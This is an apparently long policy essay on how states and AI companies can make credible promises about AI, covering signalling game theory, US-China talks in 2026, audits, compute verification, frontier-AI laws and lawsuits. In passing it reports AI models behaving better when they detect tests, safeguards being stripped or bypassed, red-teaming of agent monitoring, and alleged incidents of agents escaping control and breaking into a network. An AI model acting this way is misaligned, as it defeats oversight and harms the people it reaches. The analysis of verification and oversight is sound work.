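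### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest identify two problems that make promises of restraint hard to believe. One is the power shift problem, which is that a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a state that has acquired overwhelming power. For example, if AI makes a country many times richer, it may hardly notice losing a sum that would hurt it now. The state's past conduct also becomes a poor guide to how it will behave, because other states could still resist it then.

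The type shift problem is that a state's leaders and their aims change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may have left office before the state gains its advantage, and even the same president may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. No government has ever held that much power, so rivals have no precedent to judge by and may assume the worst.

### The four kinds of cost in one case

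Patell and Guest apply the four kinds of costly signal (sunk, installment, tying hands and reducible) to a game between two states. Their model uses symbols instead of numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival thinks there is a 30% chance that it is aggressive. The leading state can send a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leading state acquires a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

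Each side loses 20 in a war and neither gains nor loses in peace. If a state exploits its rival, the rival loses 100, while the state gains 60 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. Without a signal, the rival expects to lose 30 by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it attacks. It would wait only if it put the chance of exploitation at 20% or less.

The table shows the leading state's payoff when it gives up 70 to send a signal and the rival then holds back. If the leading state sends no signal, the rival attacks and the leading state gets −20, whatever its type.

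| Kind of cost | Either type signals and keeps the peace | Aggressive state signals and exploits its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −70 | −10 |
| Installment | −70 | −10 |
| Tying hands | 0 | −10 |
| Reducible | 0 | −10 |

In this example, a restrained state cannot set itself apart by paying a sunk cost, because an aggressive state would pay any amount that it would. The restrained state would pay at most 20, since its only gain is avoiding the war. The aggressive state avoids the same war and can also gain 60 by exploiting its advantage, so it would pay up to 80. If the signal costs less than 20, both types would pay, and the rival still sees a 30% chance of aggression. If it costs between 20 and 80, only the aggressive state would pay, so a payment of 70 would be evidence of aggression. If it costs more than 80, neither would pay.

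Installment costs fail for the same reason, and a state that had come to dominate the others could also simply stop paying them.

This result depends on both types losing equally from war. If a restrained state lost 90 from war and an aggressive one still lost only 20, the restrained state would be willing to send a signal that the aggressive one would not. Rivals would then have to know how much each type dreaded war, which is about as hard to observe as a state's intentions.

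Tying hands works better because the state incurs the penalty only if it exploits its advantage. The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain, which is 60 here. With a penalty of 70, even an aggressive state prefers peace, so both types make the promise and keep it. The promise therefore doesn't reveal which type the rival faces. That would make a signal useless in other settings, but here the rival doesn't need to know, because the penalty outweighs the gain for both types.

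The promise can reveal a state's type only in an unusual case. Suppose an aggressive state expects to lose 30 if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival would catch up. If the penalty for breaking the promise is more than 80, the gain from exploitation plus the cost of war, the aggressive state would rather fight now than promise. Only a restrained state would then promise, so the rival could tell the two types apart. But the rival would attack any state that refused, so the more informative signal would lead to war with the aggressive type.

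It is hard to see who would impose a penalty of 70. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments usually punish one another by withholding future cooperation, which a dominant state might not need. If the power shift also raised the gains of domination from 60 to 600, a penalty of 70 would no longer deter an aggressive state.

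Type shift, such as a change of leadership, can also undo a signal. Suppose the rival is certain that the present leaders are restrained but sees a 25% chance that aggressive ones will replace them before the advantage arrives. If it expects those successors to exploit the advantage, it loses 25 on average by waiting and only 20 by attacking, so it attacks even though it believes the present government's promise. The danger is greatest when the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough to deter moderately ambitious leaders but not more aggressive ones. A penalty that exceeded even the most aggressive successor's gain would still work after a change of government.

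### Assets in escrow

A reducible cost needs to be as large as a penalty for breaking a promise, but it doesn't depend on voters or on allies with leverage. In the example, an aggressive state that had left a deposit of 70 in escrow with a third party would lose more than it gained by exploiting its advantage. A drawback in the model is that if the rival attacks anyway, the United States loses the deposit on top of the cost of the war.

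One difficulty is deciding when the third party should return the assets. If the date were fixed, an aggressive government could wait until then to act. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This would avoid the need for a return date, but it would also give the host leverage over the United States even while the United States kept its word.

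Another problem is that Congress would probably never approve a deposit large enough to matter to a country made vastly richer by powerful AI. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as the prized historical artefacts that Patell and Guest mention.

An aggressive state might also take its assets back by force. If the third party could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, the aggressor would have to strike its rival and the third party at the same time, which is harder than striking either alone. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of this today.

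### Removing the option of abuse

A state could also try to make the abuse impossible, so that rivals need not rely on its intentions or on penalties. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might ensure that its AI systems lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing radically new weapons, or that they refused to use such abilities against another country's sovereignty, even on the government's orders.

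Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably refuse harmful requests. Users keep finding ways around developers' restrictions, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can cheaply remove much of its safety training. Dangerous abilities are also hard to leave out, because they may appear as a model improves in general.

Even if the United States succeeded, its rivals would need evidence of this for every American system they knew of. The United States might be reluctant to provide that evidence because it could also help them build better models. Rivals would also need to be sure that no secret system existed. An inspector can examine a known data centre, but ruling out an unknown one might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

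Another obstacle is that a harmless system can produce dangerous inventions. If an AI helped scientists develop a new material or sensor, the armed forces could use the invention in a weapon without further help from the AI. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this might also rule out much valuable research.

Finally, a restricted system might help build a successor without the restriction, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next. Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult and risky, because developers need to be able to change a system's goals if they turn out to be wrong. A method for making an AI's behaviour permanent could preserve bad principles as easily as good ones.

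Partial guarantees might be more practical. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It would have to recognise an attack correctly, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A weapon that switches itself off outside a permitted area only has to detect its own location. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the US arsenal, since the United States could otherwise attack with the rest.

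### Cheaper measures and uncertain rivals

Patell and Guest also list measures that a government could start now. It could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, or appoint officials with a long record of caution about the use of force. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. Legislators would have to word this requirement carefully to cover autonomous systems. A 2014 bill would have required consultation on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by autonomous systems might meet neither condition.

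These measures are modest, and some could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules for AI-designed weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close. A company can draw a similar conclusion from a competitor's warning about a dangerous model.

Patell and Guest nevertheless conclude that restraint is more feasible than the hardest case suggests, because real rivals are unsure whether the leading state will gain a decisive advantage. In the worked example, the rival was certain of it. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80% chance that the leading state will get it. With a 30% chance of aggression, the overall risk is about 14%, so the rival waits even without a signal. A more suspicious rival that puts the chance of aggression at 50% faces a risk of 24% and attacks. But if diplomacy and new laws reduced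 that 50% to 40%, the risk would fall to about 19% and the rival would wait.

The measures need to last only until the rival catches up or the two sides reach a settlement. But by this reasoning, modest signals are valuable only when a rival is close to its threshold for attacking. A government that regards nuclear war as almost as bad as domination is probably far from attacking, and one that is certain of American hostility would need much more than a new law to be reassured.

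### The American declaration on military AI

In February 2023 the US State Department issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a final version that November. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, to test it for clearly defined uses, and to make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

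Outsiders can check whether a government has published a policy on autonomous weapons, as the United States has, but they cannot check the tests or legal reviews, which are mostly secret. The US declaration on military AI in February 2023 therefore reassured mainly America's friends. China did sign a vaguer call to action at a summit in The Hague that month, so it had not refused all discussion of military AI.

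The Pentagon's later conduct also weakened the signal. In early 2026 it refused to promise Anthropic that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons. The declaration does not ban such weapons, so the refusal did not violate it, but a foreign general would probably learn more from the dispute than from the declaration.

One of CSET's two case studies of governments covered military AI, where its main worry was accidental escalation, in which one state misreads another's actions or intentions and responds with force. Clear public commitments can reduce that risk. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarises an article on President Biden's executive order on AI in which Owen Daniels, who co-wrote the study, also stressed the value of clear signals. Trump revoked that order, giving foreign governments a recent example of type shift.

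### The statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites this understanding and the talks on AI in Geneva as evidence of progress between the two countries.

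The statement required neither government to give anything up and gave neither a way to inspect the other's command system. It is still fairly believable because both governments want to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war. That shared interest might weaken if one side came to fear that the other would gain a decisive advantage, since a government that expected to lose its leaders in a first strike could be tempted to automate its retaliation.

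Biden's statement with Xi is narrower than the United States' 2022 promise to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. It covers only the decision itself. An officer could make that decision within minutes because of an AI system's mistaken warning, and both governments could still say they had complied with the statement.

Siddiqui and colleagues found other common interests when they compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents. The two countries' documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. But the researchers collected them in April 2024, before the change of American administration, and similar wording does not show that the two governments would act alike.

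### Signals about democratic values

CSET's other government case study concerns "democratic AI", the idea that democracies should develop and use AI in ways that respect rights and freedoms. A government that promises this is telling its citizens and allies that it will not use AI to repress people. CSET found that such signals can alienate partners. A government that does not consider itself a democracy, or dislikes being judged on how democratic it is, may conclude that it cannot join the coalition.

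Some governments can turn to China instead of the United States for AI partnerships. In July 2026 China formed such partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The United States would need the cooperation of some of these countries to reach a worldwide agreement on dangerous AI, or to prevent secret data centres on their territory. The more it presents its lead in AI as a victory for democracy, the more reason China's government has to fear what the United States would do with that lead. A promise to respect sovereignty would be more likely to reassure Beijing, but it might disappoint allies who want the United States to defend human rights.

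### The US–China exchanges of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that in May they agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. They also endorsed "strategic stability", a phrase the two sides define differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

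A state that tries to reassure a rival can look weak to it. Chinese observers disagreed about what the American interest in talks meant. Fudan University (2026) said the May summit had made the discussion of AI more pragmatic and called the long-term prospects promising. Asia Times reported that state media and commentators saw the proposal for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead, and that they expected Washington to tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway.

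American officials gave the sceptics some support. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who has led much of the diplomacy on AI, said in June that the biggest risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). If Bessent believes this, he should expect Chinese officials to see an American lead the same way.

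Later that month, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This was probably wise, since a demand for chip controls had given Chinese officials a reason to dismiss Amodei's call for caution. The two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

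CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that on 26 September the US and China announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. China said the wider dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI. Bessent expected it to cover the testing of models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary did not list these subjects.

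Outsiders can check whether the two sides meet, but not much else. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what should follow an alert. Without shared answers, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack. The channel would be more credible if a government used it to report something embarrassing. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network and Washington reported this before Beijing noticed, China would have good evidence that the United States took the arrangement seriously.

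After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". The second version would allow an autonomous system to choose targets after a human had started the operation.

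*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, says Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Xi may have agreed to more than the report includes, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a commitment. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

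Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global rules for AI on the day of the meeting. Bessent argued that competition was unrelated to the promise of human involvement. He was right that a country can compete hard and still keep humans in charge of its weapons. But the chip controls reduce American companies' sales and visibly hold China back, so they give Chinese officials better evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead than that it would show restraint once ahead.

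A promise to keep humans involved in decisions to use AI weapons offers some protection against accidental war, but it does not address a rival's fear of being deliberately subdued. A president who decided to subdue a rival with AI weapons could give the order in person and still keep the promise.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how American safety measures can look from China. Dong accepts that advanced models are dangerous, but argues that terms such as "responsible scaling" also protect American companies and make export controls respectable. Dong's example is Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected institutions, where Dong says access follows geopolitical camps more than safety records. The June export order does not fit this pattern well, because it shut out America's allies as well as China.

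Dong is equally sceptical of China's own assurances, and writes that even a sincere, open safety pledge gives Washington little reassurance without outside checks. Dong thinks cooperation should come before trust, although diplomats often want to rebuild trust first. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons while they still distrusted each other, because each could check on the other through satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections.

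## Audits, verification and law: making false signals expensive

Claims about AI safety are seldom as easy to check as the number of missile launchers during the Cold War, which satellites could count. A careless developer can announce that it monitors every AI agent it runs as easily as a careful one can. The claim is more believable if someone independent can inspect the monitoring, if the company faces a penalty for a false claim, or if it cannot later change the claim secretly. These remedies depend on one another, because a penalty deters nobody if no one checks the claim, and an inspection achieves little if the company can rewrite the claim shortly beforehand.

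### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor sees

Most outside reviews of AI developers are voluntary. The developer chooses the reviewer, decides which systems the reviewer can examine and often has a say in what the reviewer publishes. The developer may also pay the reviewer, and even an unpaid reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

An example shows how much these terms matter. Suppose 30 of every 100 developers have a serious flaw in their safeguards. An auditor with full access finds the flaw in 60% of those cases and never reports one that doesn't exist. The auditor gives clean reports to the 70 sound developers and to 12 of the flawed ones, so about 15% of the developers with a clean report have a serious flaw.

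| Terms of the audit | Share of developers with a clean report that still have the flaw |
|---|---|
| Full access, and the auditor always publishes | 15% |
| Access to half the systems, so the auditor finds only 30% of flaws | 23% |
| Full access, but the developer hires three auditors and publishes only the best report | 25% |

In the last case, readers learn little more from the clean report than they would from no audit, even though every auditor is honest. Requiring developers to announce every audit they commission would prevent this. A regulator could also choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that the auditor would not lose its next job over a harsh report. Developers may need to remove some details before publication to protect real secrets, but the auditor should then be free to state whether the removals changed the conclusions.

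Even on the best terms, a clean report means only that one auditor found nothing in certain systems at a certain time. An AI model may also behave better when it detects a test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, call for tests that still work on such models and for secure access for independent testers. Brundage mentions the Volkswagen scandal as a sign of how hard it is to verify even a much narrower technology. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

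### An outside review of Anthropic's monitoring

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes a recent review of Anthropic by David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Rein spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking with permission, to find weaknesses) part of the company's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents. He found several new weaknesses.

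That result is partly reassuring, because Rein evidently had enough access to find real faults, and a company that only wanted a certificate would have avoided such a visit. But he examined only some of the systems, so the condition of the rest is unknown. A second visit to check the repairs would be better evidence of Anthropic's governance capacity than the number of faults found in the first.

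In separate work on the risk that its models might sabotage its operations, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions. Documents that predate a review are especially useful because their writers were not trying to impress the reviewer. Charnock and colleagues cite research which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. This is good for safety, but it makes an announced visit a poor guide to how they normally work. Permanent evaluators, like those Anthropic promised in September, should see more typical behaviour.

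### Checking claims about training and computing power

A foreign government may suspect that a developer and its own government are lying together, so it needs evidence that neither can easily fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a foreign government could get such evidence about projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A country or company declares what it has done with its chips. A verifier then has to establish that the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, that they pass the agreed tests, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist.

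Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent methods.

| Method | What it could prove | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip ran, in the greatest detail | Some versions are common, but none is yet secure enough against a determined state |
| Network taps that record data passing between chips | Whether a cluster ran only the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis, though some could fit existing chips |
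| Sensors that measure, for example, power use | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Needs research, new sensors and secure computers for checking samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation, if accounts conflict | Could start soon, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | States already have the agencies, but outsiders can't easily check their findings |

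The sensors are used for compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the verifier confirms that permitted work used 18 million of them, 3.6 million remain. A forbidden training run that needs 5 million cannot have taken place there. But if the confirmed figure could be 10% too high, as many as 5.4 million chip-hours may be unaccounted for, which is enough for the run. Two such data centres could also have shared the run, even if the measurements were perfect. The verifier therefore needs accurate measurements and a complete list of data centres.

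The verifier can confirm the declared work by re-running randomly chosen pieces of it and comparing the results. A cheat will look for the weakest check. If the verifier would catch 90% of false declarations at known sites but only 30% of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden one. Overlapping methods help, because three independent checks that each catch half of all violations will together catch about 88%.

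Whistleblowing is the most readily available of these methods, but its value depends on how many people know the secret. If 200 people know about a hidden project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. If only ten people know, the chance is about 10%. As AI takes over more of the work, a project may need fewer people, which would weaken this check.

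Most of the technology is much further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records already show who rented how many chips. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who don't. Reliable counters inside the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another 4 years to become widespread. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so the present manufacturers could no longer ensure that every chip had a counter.

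Governments could verify agreements with less technology if they allowed inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. This would establish where the chips are, but not how they are being used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather evidence of use by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust. The verifier would still have to work out from the record whether the activity broke the rules.

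### Secrecy, and whether safety is the harder problem

The best evidence about a training run is the model, the data and the code, which developers also most want to keep secret. An inspector who could copy them might give a rival the results of years of work, or let criminals obtain a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides guard, where the verifier can re-run samples without taking anything away. Some chips can also block any program that both parties have not approved, so a test can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect those secrets from a well-resourced state.

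Verification equipment can also be abused. If a monitoring device can switch off chips used to break the rules, whoever controls it has power over another country's economy. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Ansari argues that the equipment only has to make tampering detectable, which is the principle nuclear inspectors follow.

Brundage considers work on credible signals urgent and sees encouraging precedents in other fields. Inspectors routinely check chemical factories for weapons production without exposing trade secrets. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested whether they could reliably measure underground nuclear explosions. Brundage wants similar trials for AI, starting with companies. He also favours compulsory disclosure, because a company that reveals information alone may help its competitors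 but loses much less if they all have to reveal it too.

One reply is that being safe is harder than showing it. A developer can't prove to others what it doesn't know itself. Today, if tests show that a company's strongest model lacks dangerous abilities, outsiders mainly need to be sure that the company tested the right model and has no secret project. Once models clearly have those abilities, the company will need another reason to believe they are safe, and nobody yet knows what evidence would be good enough.

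The reply is right about which problem is harder. Baker and colleagues similarly concede that verifying compliance with a rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. But the two problems are connected, because a company that knows its rivals are taking precautions has less reason to rush its work on the harder one. Better verification could therefore help make AI safer as well as easier to trust.

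### What California, New York and the European Union require

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first American state law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency. New York followed with the RAISE Act and rewrote much of it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. In the EU, developers of the most capable models have duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet them.

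| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories must write one, follow it and give it to the AI Office |
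| Revisions | The developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Largely modelled on California's rules | The developer must send the AI Office the new text and explain how and why it changed |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
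| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover |

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a company in California must also publish a transparency report, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, before it releases or modifies a frontier model. New York's law creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer over false statements, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

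The American penalties are small for companies of this size. If a company earned $20 million by releasing a model a week early, in breach of its own framework, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if officials caught every breach. A company with a worldwide turnover of $30 billion could face an EU fine of up to $900 million, which might deter it even if officials caught only one breach in 40. However, officials rarely impose the maximum.

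All three systems make it harder to revise a promise quietly, but none stops a company from weakening it. In the earlier example, a careless developer lost 20 by breaking its promise and only 3 by weakening it first. The new laws increase the loss from a breach and make weakening a promise somewhat more embarrassing, because the company has to explain the change. Zhu's finding that companies left most material changes unclear suggests these explanations are worth having. But California's 30 days run from the date of the change, so a company may release a model without a safeguard before the public learns that the safeguard is gone.

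The laws may also miss some of the most informative incidents. An analysis for the California Legislature says that lawmakers limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. A company that lost control of its agents without hurting anyone might therefore have nothing to report under those categories. The analysis also says that lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

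Some reports stay confidential. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the California Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests. The EU code asks companies to describe how they use each model, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues object that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information companies must give. They propose specific questions, such as what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and how long agents work without human direction.

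### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know where an inspector should look for a false report. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting rules that stop certain employees from disclosing, openly or anonymously, a danger to public health or safety or a violation of the Act. The agreements OpenAI once gave departing staff show why such a ban matters.

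The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem by chance may not qualify. It applies to reports made to the authorities or to managers, but not to journalists. A former employee's public silence is therefore still hard to interpret, though officials may know more than the public.

Brundage would go further and pay people for accurate reports, as the American financial regulator does for tips about fraud. People anywhere in the world could earn a reward, for example by exposing a secret data centre. If the rewards worked, they would rarely be paid, because the expectation of being reported would deter cheating. Brundage warns that a badly designed scheme could encourage people to invent violations, leak valuable secrets or put themselves in danger.

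### The federal inquiry and California's lawsuit

Authorities can also use older laws against deception. At the end of September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that press reports of the confirmation didn't describe which conduct the agency was examining, and that an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. In October the agency sent both companies subpoenas (legal demands for evidence), according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

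The FTC also planned to request information from METR. An outside reviewer may be a better source than the company, but developers could become less willing to show reviewers their problems if the reviewers' notes might end up with a regulator. A legal right of access would protect reviewers from this because their access would not depend on developers' goodwill.

In a suit filed on 16 November, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and withheld details from investigators. As of early December, no court had ruled on these allegations. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed risks and suppressed internal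 safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control in tests on more than 80 occasions, although it had told the public about only 27. Outsiders could not have found the larger number themselves. If these figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents. That doesn't prove deception, because the other incidents may have been minor or OpenAI may have used a narrower definition in public. The court could settle this by examining the full list.

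Xinhua also reports two statements that show how an accurate assurance can leave a false impression. OpenAI said the July break-in at Hugging Face did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but a hurried reader of OpenAI's statement would probably conclude that neither company's customers were affected.

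California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million users who had received a misleading assurance, the total would be $5 billion. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and an order requiring OpenAI to stop them. The order could matter more than the money, because OpenAI could not revise it the way it revises its own framework.

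### Safety claims in share offerings

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement a company files before a public share sale misstates an important fact or misleads them by omitting one. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A false publicity claim on the company's website can therefore become expensive once the company repeats it in the filing.

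This risk depends on the kind of claim. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "we are deeply committed to safety" as too vague to rely on. "Our board reviews every frontier model before release" is a factual claim, and releasing one without review would make it false. Opinions fall in between. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out facts that undermine it, so "we believe our safeguards are adequate" would be risky if the company's own tests had suggested otherwise.

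Anthropic's filing devotes 69,800 words to risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies rarely tell prospective shareholders this, but the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic is careful. Listing a risk protects a company from investors who might later claim they weren't warned, so lawyers for a careless developer would advise it to include the same warning.

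A warning can still be false if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that investors could sue Facebook on this ground, because the company had warned that people might misuse its users' data when it already knew of such misuse. An AI company would run a similar risk if it warned that its agents "could" exceed their instructions after they had already done so.

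However, the law protects investors, who can recover only their own losses. If an accident harmed the public but left the share price unchanged, shareholders would have nothing to claim. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz also finds that the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic is more willing than the filing suggests, its legal caution has made its intentions harder to judge.

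### Whether liability makes companies say less

Companies often object that if every statement can become evidence against them, they will promise less and disclose less. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California, in a case that seems to prove the point. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% risk that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement, in an amended filing, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups argue that the defendants "are not wrong" about the danger and that the court should therefore stop them.

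A lawyer who read this complaint might well advise a chief executive to stop giving estimates. But silence would carry some risk too, because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand internal documents, and a company that knew of a danger and hid it would look worse than one that had warned people. The groups' case is also about what the companies are building, and the groups use the warnings mainly as evidence that the companies knew the risks.

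Fewer promises may also be an improvement. Suppose a claim such as "we monitor every training run" earns a developer a reputation worth 5. It turns out to be false for 10% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones, and there are 50 of each. Without liability, all 100 make the claim, and 65 of the claims are true. If every false claim brings a penalty of 20, careful developers expect to lose 2 and still make the claim, while careless ones expect to lose 12 and stay silent. The number of claims falls to 50, of which 90% are true.

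The objection is correct if the penalty is too heavy. With a penalty of 60, even careful developers expect to lose 6, more than they gain from the claim, so nobody makes it. A duty to answer can solve this. If refusing to answer carries a penalty of 3, a careful developer does better to make the claim, because its expected net loss is only 1. A careless developer will refuse or admit that its monitoring is incomplete, and either response is informative. Securities law already penalises omissions as well as false statements, which may be one reason Anthropic's list of risks is so long.

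The evidence from safety frameworks is less clear. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 made it an offence in California for large developers to break their own frameworks. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic's stated reasons were mainly competitors and unreliable tests, and it had been weakening parts of the policy before the law existed. The same revision also added Risk Reports, which a company trying to say as little as possible would not have done.

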